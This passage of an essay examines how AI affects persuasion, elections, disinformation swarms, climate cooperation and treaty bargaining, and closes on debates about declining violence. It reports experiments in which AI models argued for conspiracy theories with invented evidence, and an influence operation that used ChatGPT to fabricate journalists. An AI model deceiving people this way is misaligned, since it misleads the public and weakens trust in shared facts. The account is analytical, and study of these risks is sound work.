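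| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

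Neither side had a consistent advantage unless the AI had to be truthful. The last three models were allowed to invent evidence and did, and between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims for the theories were false. GPT-5.2 was also allowed to, but it usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so belief in it fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but other developers had not.

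Instructing a model to be accurate also gives only partial protection. Under that instruction, GPT-4o still increased belief by 4.6 points, partly by selecting true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. A malicious actor who runs an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

Three other results suggest that the truth has an advantage. AI was more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7 per cent when AI argued for the theory. A second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 points after AI argued against it. After AI argued for it,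 the share rose by at most nine points, and the rise was not statistically significant.

However, these posts were hypothetical, and participants immediately received a correction and an admission that the AI had misled them, which targets of a real campaign usually wouldn't get. The participants were also unsure about the theory to begin with, so the results may not apply to committed believers or to people who had never considered it.

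### Looking for the effect in elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) came closest to measuring AI's effect on an election. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, conversations with AI moved opposing voters roughly ten points towards a candidate. But the participants were study volunteers, and the experiments presumably had no effect on the actual results.

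Campaigns have mostly used AI to make advertisements. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements for the November 2026 American midterms. More than 90 per cent of this money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists from both parties doubted that the advertisements had mattered much. Their view is only an opinion, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements. But it is consistent with what experts told Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, about the 2024 election: false claims spread widely, but mostly by old methods, such as real pictures taken out of context.

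The experiments suggest why the effects have been hard to see. They tested conversations, which differ from advertisements, and few voters will argue about policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless they are paid. If 2 per cent of voters did, and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point, of which only about 0.04 points would remain ten months later. A quarter-point shift could decide an extremely close vote, but the campaign would have to reach people just before they voted, and its rivals could do the same.

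AI may have done more harm to trust than to opinions. KPBS reports a survey in which 61 per cent of Americans, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, were concerned that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) had affected the midterms. This doesn't show that deepfakes had any effect, but people who expect fakes have a reason to doubt real footage too. Chatbots are not yet much help in detecting fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently rejected false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

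### Crowds that do not exist

The fake opponents of the flood defence would cost much less if AI wrote their messages. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that groups of AI agents will imitate human communities well enough to manipulate beliefs across whole populations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, builds on their work to define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to people's reactions, and work towards a common goal of influencing people, with some independence from their operators.

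By this definition, the best-documented recent campaigns were not swarms. Ahmed describes one that OpenAI stopped in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The writing was good enough that some legitimate outlets published it. But people directed the invented journalists, and publication does not show that readers believed the stories.

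The forecast is plausible because its parts already exist. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated with one another in the July attack on Hugging Face, though they were not trying to persuade anyone, and single chatbots are very persuasive. But nobody seems to have shown a swarm changing what a real population believes, and a swarm would also have to get past platforms' checks for fake accounts. Unlike a single persuader, a swarm can succeed without winning an argument, just by making a minority look like a majority, but none of the persuasion trials tested this.

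### Cheaper climate misinformation

On climate change, too, there is better evidence about what AI can write than about the effects of its writing. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants trusted fake climate articles equally whether AI or people had written them. AI's advantage here is therefore its lower cost. If a campaign can already afford to publish as many false articles as people will read, cheaper writing adds little. It matters more in languages and regions where hiring writers used to be too expensive.

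*Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) points out that AI can also find and rebut such claims on a large scale. It cites a World Economic Forum report in which 53 per cent of respondents chose AI-generated misinformation as a major global risk, second only to extreme weather. That figure measures how worried people were in 2024, not whether AI had changed their views on climate.

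AI does not automatically increase support for climate action either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases supposedly from their own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity. They also seemed to make parents think a good outcome was less likely, which could discourage them from contributing. A letter is a fixed message with few facts, so the lack of effect on policy support and donations fits the finding that AI persuades best through conversations full of information.

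### A machine that looks for agreement

AI can help a group find out what its members agree on, as well as persuade people of an answer somebody has already chosen. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people. Small groups in Britain discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and climate change.

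Each group member first wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. Members then ranked and criticised the leading statements, and the system revised them. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest lead, but even a system that only equalled a human mediator could serve far more groups at once.

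Group members often moved towards a shared position, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many members held them, but after the round of criticism the system gave minority views more than proportional weight. Some people would welcome this as protection against the majority, while others would call it a bias. Either way, the designers influence the result through their choice of training objective.

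*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the political theorist Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Volpe also argues that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants could not talk to one another directly. A statement that everybody accepts may also be too vague to settle anything.

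For joint action, the more serious limitation is that the participants gave up nothing by agreeing. Ten countries might all endorse a statement that somebody should pay for the disease network, then each wait for the others to pay. The machine can still correct people's common tendency to underestimate how many others share their concern. In the collective-risk game, that correction alone could be enough to make giving worthwhile.

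People need other tools to trust reports of who is contributing. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends building AI fact-checkers and systems that impartially monitor compliance with agreements. The organisation accepts that malicious groups could exploit better forecasting and negotiation tools, but guesses that such groups are uncommon. It also notes that powerful actors will get the best tools first unless somebody works to spread them. A monitoring system will help most if rivals can examine its data and methods, because people who fear manipulation have good reason to distrust a convincing report they cannot check.

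### Whoever holds the most conversations

AI persuasion favours whoever uses it most, unless developers build in a preference for the truth, and even that gives the truth only a limited advantage. In one experiment, when GPT-4o had to be accurate, its arguments against conspiracy theories moved belief about 2.4 times as much as its arguments for them. A campaign promoting the theories would still move average belief further than one debunking them if it reached three times as many people and effects in the wider population resembled those in the experiment.

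So far, reaching people has been the main obstacle for both sides. That could change if many people come to rely on a few chatbots for news and advice. The companies that run those chatbots would then have more influence over shared facts than any outside campaign. They could use it to keep a population well informed, as the results for GPT-5.2 suggest, or to favour their own interests.

Joint action is also easier to prevent than to bring about. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, AI that promoted a conspiracy theory tended to produce many small increases in belief. Small doubts spread over many people can be enough to stop a group that is close to its threshold. A campaign against a climate treaty can therefore succeed by making enough people unsure whether other countries are keeping their promises, without convincing anyone that the climate is stable.

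## Will AI make agreement on climate change and other global risks harder or easier?

Doubts about what other countries are doing are especially damaging to a climate treaty, because limiting global warming requires expensive action by many countries at once. Other shared risks require different kinds of effort. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort decides the outcome. Cutting global emissions depends on all countries' combined efforts, while eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least. A vaccine needs only one successful developer, and a ban on a weapon needs restraint from every country that could build it.

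### Vaccines, outbreaks and weapons

Free riding does the least damage when one country's success is enough for everyone. Suppose a vaccine costs £2 billion to develop and is worth £5 billion to one rich country. That country should pay for it even if nobody else contributes. If AI cuts the cost to £500 million, several smaller countries might each find it worth paying for alone, so somebody is more likely to develop it. Rivalry can also help, because at least one laboratory is more likely to succeed when more of them are trying to be first. Countries would still have to agree on how to make and share the doses, and AI does much less to speed that up.

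A country can also act alone against others' wishes. Barrett has argued that one government could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which might disturb rainfall elsewhere. If AI made this easier to plan, countries would need an agreement to restrain the one most eager to start.

Disease control depends on the weakest participant. Somalia had the last natural case of smallpox in 1977, and if the virus had survived there, every other country would have had to keep vaccinating. Suppose 180 countries each have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing a new disease, and ten poor countries each have a 90 per cent chance. The chance that all 190 succeed is about 29 per cent. If AI raised the 180 countries to 100 per cent, the chance that all succeed would rise only to 35 per cent. If AI instead raised the ten poor countries to 99 per cent,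 it would rise to 76 per cent. AI would help most if it brought cheap diagnosis to clinics with few doctors. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for that. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the smallpox campaign during the Cold War.

A weapons ban requires each country to believe the others are complying. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. AI could help inspectors compare satellite images, customs records and scientific papers, and faster detection makes cheating less attractive, as in the repeated game described earlier. But AI could also let a small team do the work of a large institute, which would leave inspectors less to find. A missile silo is easy to recognise from above, while a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes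 vaccines. AI therefore probably helps more with controlling large weapons such as missiles than with controlling biological ones.

### Why countries free ride on the climate

Emissions cuts are harder to arrange because every country's contribution counts, but most of the benefit goes abroad. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does £150 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers 2 per cent of it, or £3. If closing a coal plant costs the country £40 for each tonne saved, the world gains £110 a tonne, but the country loses £37. Acting alone, it will make only cuts that cost less than £3 a tonne. It may also attract factories from countries with stricter rules, which makes staying out of a treaty even more profitable.

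Countries have overcome this kind of problem once. In the 1980s, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Part of the explanation is that the United States had little reason to free ride. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it almost $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country made them, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If other countries joined, the benefits would be about $3.6 trillion. It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and expected substitutes to become available.

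Poorer countries had less to gain, so the Montreal Protocol changed their incentives. Members stopped trading in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. Outsiders therefore lost more as more countries joined. Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit, because they made countries worse off if they tried to free ride. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs.

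Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs, and a ban on trading goods made with them would cover nearly everything. AI could make climate change more like the ozone problem if it produced cheap substitutes. In the example above, if better solar power and batteries cut the cost of closing the coal plant from £40 a tonne to £2, the country would close it without any treaty. AI could also help customs officers estimate the emissions from making an imported tonne of steel, so that a group of countries could tax imports from those that do little to cut emissions.

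### How much electricity does AI use?

AI also adds to emissions, most visibly through the electricity that data centres use. They used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.7 per cent of the world total of 28,200 TWh given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The agency's latest projection for data centres, in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, is 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). If world use reaches the 33,600 TWh that the agency forecast earlier in the year, data centres will use about 3 per cent of it and account for almost a tenth of the growth in demand from 2025.

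Data centres also handle email, films and banking, so AI uses only part of their electricity. But that part is growing fastest, and the agency expects centres designed for AI to account for about three quarters of the increase.

AI's effect on the climate is small so far. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk's estimate that AI and data centres produce about 0.5 per cent of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions and will add perhaps 0.1°C to global warming by 2100. The local effects can be much larger. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) says that data centres will cause about half of the growth in American electricity demand this decade, and that the Trump administration has pushed to keep coal plants open longer to supply them.

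### How much could AI save?

The most prominent optimistic estimate comes from Nicholas Stern, the economist who led a 2006 British review of the costs of climate change. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could cut emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. They put the extra emissions from all data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

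| Sector | Possible saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | Get more power from the same solar panels and wind turbines |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Make substitutes tastier and cheaper |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | Encourage sharing and make electric cars cheaper |

Stern and colleagues rated a product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-colour scale to estimate how fast people would adopt it. They converted the ratings into market shares using curves of how similar technologies had spread. They then compared the ratings they expected with and without AI.

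Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from food. Without AI, they expect substitutes to hold 8 to 14 per cent of the meat and dairy market in 2035. AI raises this to 18 to 33 per cent in their ambitious case and 27 to 50 per cent in their most ambitious one, which requires substitutes to cost no more than the originals in every category. AI may well help chemists find better proteins, but people are attached to their food, and farmers are likely to lobby against the change.

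The savings are also potential savings, measured against a future in which governments keep their announced climate pledges, so the estimate assumes the cooperation that is in doubt here. Even then, AI would close only about 36 per cent of the gap in these sectors between that future and a more ambitious path. The true potential could be larger, because the study covers only three sectors and current kinds of AI. Outsiders cannot fully check the figures, because Systemiq, the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, holds the data and has not made them openly available.

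Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, in which people respond to a more efficient technology by using it more or by spending the savings on something else that pollutes. If AI makes shared cars very cheap, for example, some bus riders will switch to them.

### Cheaper oil and faster growth

The estimate also omits oil and gas companies' use of AI to find deposits, choose where to drill and get more out of old fields. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by about 30 per cent. Cheaper production lowers prices, and people then burn more. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) finds, in an economic model that is not about AI, that when fossil energy production becomes 1 per cent more productive, the price of fossil energy falls by about 0.9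 per cent and its use rises by more than 1 per cent.

Two former Microsoft employees, Will and Holly Alpine, and two other researchers simulated a world economy in which AI improves both fossil and renewable energy. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* reports that net emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, up to 4.8 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2024. To cancel this increase, AI would have to improve renewable energy four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas. One reason is that fossil fuels still supply over 80 per cent of the world's primary energy, so the same percentage gain applies to a much bigger industry.

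The Alpines ran 64 scenarios, and emissions fell only in those where AI did nothing for fossil fuel production, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026). This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because presumably none of the scenarios gave renewables more than the four- to fivefold advantage they would need. The model also leaves out possible breakthroughs, such as fusion power or batteries that store energy for weeks. But it omits methane too, as *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* notes, and including it would probably make the result worse. The Alpines campaign against this use of AI and so have an interest in a high estimate, but they identified a real gap in earlier estimates.

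Combining the studies gives a rough range for AI's net effect on emissions. Subtracting the lowest estimate of the emissions AI adds from the highest estimate of those it saves leaves a cut of about 4.5 billion tonnes a year. Subtracting the highest estimate of added emissions from the lowest estimate of savings leaves an increase of 0.2 billion. The calculation slightly overstates AI's benefit, because the Alpines had already deducted some savings from renewable energy that Stern and colleagues also count. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a report partly funded by Google DeepMind, also describes AI's long-run effect on emissions as contested.

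AI may harm the climate most by increasing economic growth, which neither estimate of its harm includes. If AI eventually raised world output by 25 per cent, Sterman and Turliuk's model would put warming in 2100 at 3.6°C instead of 3.3°C. Emissions would stay level only if each unit of output produced 20 per cent less carbon. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes both effects in another standard model of the climate and the economy. But it assumes that AI can never directly save more than a fixed share of emissions, however much people use it, so its conclusion depends partly on the share the researchers chose. Sterman and Turliuk still think that strong policies, including a substantial price on carbon, could hold warming below 2°C.

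### Lower emissions without more cooperation

AI's effect on emissions may differ from its effect on cooperation. If AI makes solar power so cheap that every country builds it out of self-interest, emissions fall and governments have less to negotiate about. Climate diplomacy might then look weaker even as the climate problem becomes easier to solve. Economic growth can do the reverse, raising emissions but also providing more money to pay for cuts.

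If AI makes fossil fuels cheaper to extract, agreement on climate change becomes harder. An exporting country gives up more by leaving oil in the ground when each barrel is more profitable. In the coal plant example, if AI makes coal cheaper to mine and the cost of closing the plant rises from £40 to £50 a tonne, other countries must offer a larger payment or threaten a larger penalty to get it closed.

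Data centres affect cooperation more through what governments and companies will sacrifice to have them than through the carbon they emit. A government that believes it is in a race for AI may see closing a coal plant as a risk to national security as well as an expense. The American push to delay closures is the best evidence of this. Even in the United States, though, the AI race is only part of the cause, since Semafor also attributes the recent rise in coal use to higher gas prices, and the administration had other reasons to favour coal.

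Technology companies show a similar pattern. Google reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen 48 per cent since 2019, and Microsoft reported a rise of 29 per cent since 2020. Both companies had set ambitious targets for 2030, and both attributed much of the increase to data centres. Turliuk says that many large corporations are now off track for their net-zero targets and that some blame AI. Companies face no penalty for missing climate targets they set themselves, so a company that thinks it is in a race gives them up easily.

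Reported progress can hide some of this. Microsoft says that in 2025 it matched all its electricity use with renewable energy. Sterman describes another technology company that claimed its new data centre would run on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant produced no more than before, so its other customers had to get their electricity elsewhere, much of it from coal and gas.

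### The collapse in Antalya

COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, is a natural place to look for any signs that rivalry over AI is displacing climate diplomacy. The conference ended two days late without its main political agreement. Delegates disagreed mostly about whether to repeat a 2023 promise to move away from fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). They also disagreed about carbon capture and about money to help poorer countries adapt.

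Accounts differ on who was to blame for the deadlock. The EU said it could not support a text that did not acknowledge the role of fossil fuels. In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade. In Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), a think tank in Delhi says that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions.

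None of these accounts gives AI as a cause. The disputes over fossil fuels and money are decades old, and Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla* notes that UN climate talks last ended without a deal in Copenhagen in 2009. In 2017, the United States first announced that it would leave the Paris agreement. Both events came years before ChatGPT. AI might still have taken ministers' attention or money away from the climate, but nobody seems to have measured this, and the failure in Antalya is easy to explain without AI.

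Countries still cooperated in some areas. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists agreements on carbon markets, adaptation and support for workers. Many set up procedures or continued existing programmes, which required much smaller sacrifices from the parties than giving up fossil fuels would.

COP31 also produced a voluntary pledge on AI. Signatories promise to power AI with cleaner energy, make it more efficient, report its environmental effects publicly, and help developing countries use it. Discover's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) reports that only 11 governments had signed by the end of the conference. The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake in AI, were not among them, even though the pledge carries no penalties. This fits the idea that rivalry makes restraint harder, but the evidence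 is weak because almost every other government also stayed out, including many with no AI industry to protect.

Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ iklime faydadan çok zarar verebilir* (2026) reports that Holly Alpine complained before the conference that Turkey's plans for AI were incomplete because they ignored its use in producing fossil fuels. Separate UN-backed guidance asks AI companies to disclose whether they supply products for this purpose. According to Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*, the guidance identified a lack of reliable data.

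### Watching emissions from space

AI may be more useful for checking whether governments keep their climate promises than for helping them make those promises. The Climate TRACE coalition uses satellite images and AI to estimate emissions from individual power stations, mines and factories. These estimates make governments that publish false figures more likely to get caught, and give those that keep their promises a way to show it.

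The usefulness of a system for monitoring emissions depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 factories under-report their emissions, and the system catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 45 cheats and 95 honest factories, so about two accusations in three will be wrong, and any government can plausibly deny the charge. If AI reduces false alarms to 1 per cent, only about ten honest factories will be flagged, and more than four accusations in five will be right.

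But accurate warnings help only if people act on them. The UN Environment Programme alerts governments and companies to large methane leaks detected by satellite, using AI to help analyse the images. Many leaks are cheap to repair, and the gas is worth money. Yet the programme reported in 2024 that it had received replies to only about 1 per cent of some 1,200 alerts. A year later the response rate had risen to 12 per cent.

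The lack of penalties is an older problem. Canada's own published figures showed that its emissions were far above its target under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. In 2011 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it faced no penalty. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, and its compliance committee cannot punish countries that miss theirs. Better monitoring would strengthen a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which had trade penalties for countries outside it, but it does much less for an agreement under which cheating is already visible and goes unpunished.

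### Rehearsing a treaty

Negotiators could also use AI to test a treaty before signing it. In 2022 Tianyu Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced RICE-N, a simulation that combines a model of the world economy and climate with AI agents representing different regions. Each agent learns by trial and error how much to invest, how far to cut emissions and how to trade to benefit its own region. Researchers can change the negotiation rules and see which rules lead to deeper emissions cuts.

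In a basic version, regions negotiate in pairs. One proposes a cut for itself and a cut for its partner, and the partner accepts or refuses. Other researchers have used the simulation to study conditional promises, such as a region offering to cut emissions by 30 per cent if the others cut theirs by at least 20 per cent. Such a promise protects a country from making cuts while others do not. If nearly 200 countries each attached several conditions, a human negotiator would struggle to find the largest set of cuts that satisfies them all, but a computer could find it.

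The simulation is much less informative about whether countries would keep their agreements. In the basic version, the program stops a region from cutting less than it has agreed to, which is enforcement that real treaties lack. Its agents also pursue consistent economic goals, whereas real governments lose elections, protect favoured industries and sometimes refuse a profitable deal because a rival would profit more. RICE-N is therefore useful for finding rules that would fail even among rational countries, but a rule that works in the simulation may still fail in a real negotiation.

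### Bargaining at almost no cost

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes a more ambitious proposal in his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people affected by pollution or noise could settle the matter by paying one another if their rights were clear and bargaining cost nothing. In practice, finding everyone, learning what they want and enforcing the result costs too much. Krier suggests that personal AI agents could do this work for millions of people, so that detailed bargains could settle many conflicts now handled by crude general rules. He still expects governments to define basic rights and enforce contracts.

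Suppose a night flight earns an airport £10,000 and disturbs 5,000 households, each of which would pay £3 for quiet. Stopping the flight would be worth £15,000 to the households in total. If organising them costs £5 per household, the £25,000 bill exceeds that benefit, and the flight continues. If AI agents can organise them for 10 pence per household, or £500 in total, the households can pay the airport anything between £10,000 and £14,500 to stop the flight, and both sides will be better off.

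But a household might falsely claim not to mind the noise and let the others pay for the quiet, and its agent can make that claim as easily as an honest one. The economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson showed in 2000 that even without transaction costs, bargaining can fail when people are free to stay out of it. Bargaining over the climate is harder still, because countries have never agreed who owns the right to pollute. If the EU offered to pay for every coal plant that a country cancelled, some governments would plan new ones just to be paid to cancel them. Many of the people who will suffer most from warming are also not yet born and cannot send an agent.

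AI could still make ordinary diplomacy fairer. A small island state may send only a handful of people to a conference where dozens of meetings run at once. An AI system that reads and translates every draft and works out what each change would cost would help this delegation far more than it would help the EU, which already has large teams to do this. By making bargaining easier, AI is also likely to help a few neighbours who share a river more than it helps 190 governments trying to reach agreement.

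These tools help most when countries want a deal but cannot find one. In Antalya the parties understood one another's positions well, but some preferred no agreement to the one on offer. An AI mediator could have proposed a payment or an exchange of concessions that nobody had considered, but it could not have made oil exporters willing to cut their oil sales without getting something in return.

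Easier bargaining also helps groups whose cooperation harms everyone else. Companies that fix prices face the same problem as countries in a treaty, since each can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Software that spots a price cut within minutes makes breaking it less profitable. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, published in 2024, found evidence that this kind of coordination already happens without anyone meeting to arrange it. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing algorithms. Criminal gangs could likewise use AI agents to divide up victims or settle disputes without violence. Courts can refuse to enforce such bargains, but this matters less if the agents can detect and punish cheating themselves.

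## Is the pessimistic framing itself sound?

Someone could accept that AI will help fraudsters and cartels and still think pessimists are wrong about its overall effect. The power to destroy has grown for centuries, yet many kinds of violence have become rarer. If people coped with gunpowder, dynamite and the hydrogen bomb, it is fair to ask why AI should be different.

### A less violent world?

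The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) makes the best-known case that violence has declined. Its preface, quoted in Spagat's *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017), suggests that people may be living in the most peaceable era in their species' existence. Pinker describes falls in tribal raiding, murder, torture and slavery, and, since 1945, in wars between rich or powerful countries. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he writes that wars between great powers became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945 and then almost stopped. His case for a change in these wars therefore rests on the decades since 1945, because the preceding four centuries and more fit the pattern a pessimist would expect.

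Pinker measures violence by deaths as a share of the population. If total deaths were the measure, he argues in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, halving a country's population while its murder rate stayed the same would count as more progress than cutting the rate by a third. As a share of the population, the death tolls of at least nine earlier atrocities may have been worse than that of the Second World War.

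The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied that we can learn almost nothing about the largest wars from a few peaceful decades. Their 2015 paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. A single war can kill more people than hundreds of others combined, so an average death toll calculated before that war is far too low. Wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52 per cent.

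That figure is a little unfair to Pinker, because few ancient wars could kill five million people when the whole world had about 200 million. When Cirillo and Taleb scale past deaths up to today's population, the average gap between such wars falls to 35 years, and the chance of sixty years without one falls to about 18 per cent. That chance is still too high for sixty quiet years to show that the world has changed. In 2015 they concluded that the data neither supported nor contradicted a change. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb asserts that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing, but the data are too sparse to rule out a decline.

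In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) made a more careful analysis, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Large wars began every 2.7 years on average from 1914 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset then simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Large wars would have to stay this infrequent until about 2100 before anyone could be confident that the change was not due to luck. His results are consistent with a modest improvement since 1945, but not a dramatic one.

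Pinker denies that he called a great war impossible, and he cites evidence besides the number of wars. Developed countries shortened military service, spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, and stopped planning to conquer one another. Some of these trends have since reversed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and annexed part of it, and conflicts between states had become more common by 2025.

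Pinker accepts that war can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive, and this is the most important point for AI. His evidence on murder is more reassuring than his evidence on war, because no single murder can dominate the total. The long fall in murder rates is a good reason to doubt that better technology makes ordinary years more violent, but it provides very little evidence about rare catastrophes. Nielsen agrees that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology created, and says he would probably leave the worry to later generations if superintelligence were not approaching. He fears that superintelligence will create problems faster than people can solve them.

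### What can survivors learn from surviving?

Bostrom thinks luck has kept civilisation from destroying itself. One reason to take this seriously is observer selection, meaning people can only look back on histories in which somebody survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each have a 1 per cent chance of extinction in a century, and another 1,000 each have a 50 per cent chance. About 990 of the first group and 500 of the second survive. If a surviving civilisation considers itself equally likely to be any of these 1,490, it should think it has about a one in three chance of belonging to the dangerous group. Its survival is some evidence of safety, but not much. Philosophers disagree about this way of counting, and on some views survival is no evidence at all.

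This reply works only for disasters that leave almost nobody alive. A war that killed 15 per cent of humanity, which Bostrom would count as devastation, would leave the other 85 per cent to record it. Observer selection therefore can't explain why no such war has happened since 1945. The statistics of rare events are a better answer to Pinker.

Pinker also doubts that the world was ever very close to nuclear war. In his *Frequently Asked Questions* he draws on the political scientist John Mueller, who compares leaders in a crisis to people climbing a ladder. They grow more frightened with each rung and look for a way back down. This may well describe Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it is no reason to expect restraint from someone who wants a catastrophe.

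### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly enough for people to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies.

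Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describe the stages by which AI comes into use. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals try them, and eventually people reorganise their work around them. Each stage takes time, so a model's test scores are a poor guide to its effects. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he says he expects the effects to take decades, though he is glad that people study threats to humanity's existence.

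An article from the publisher O'Reilly gives one of his examples. Fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users, had been using its reasoning models on a given day. When OpenAI's chief executive published those figures in August 2025, he added that the shares had already risen to 7 and 24 per cent. ChatGPT had just begun choosing the model for its users, replacing a menu that had caused part of the delay in adoption.

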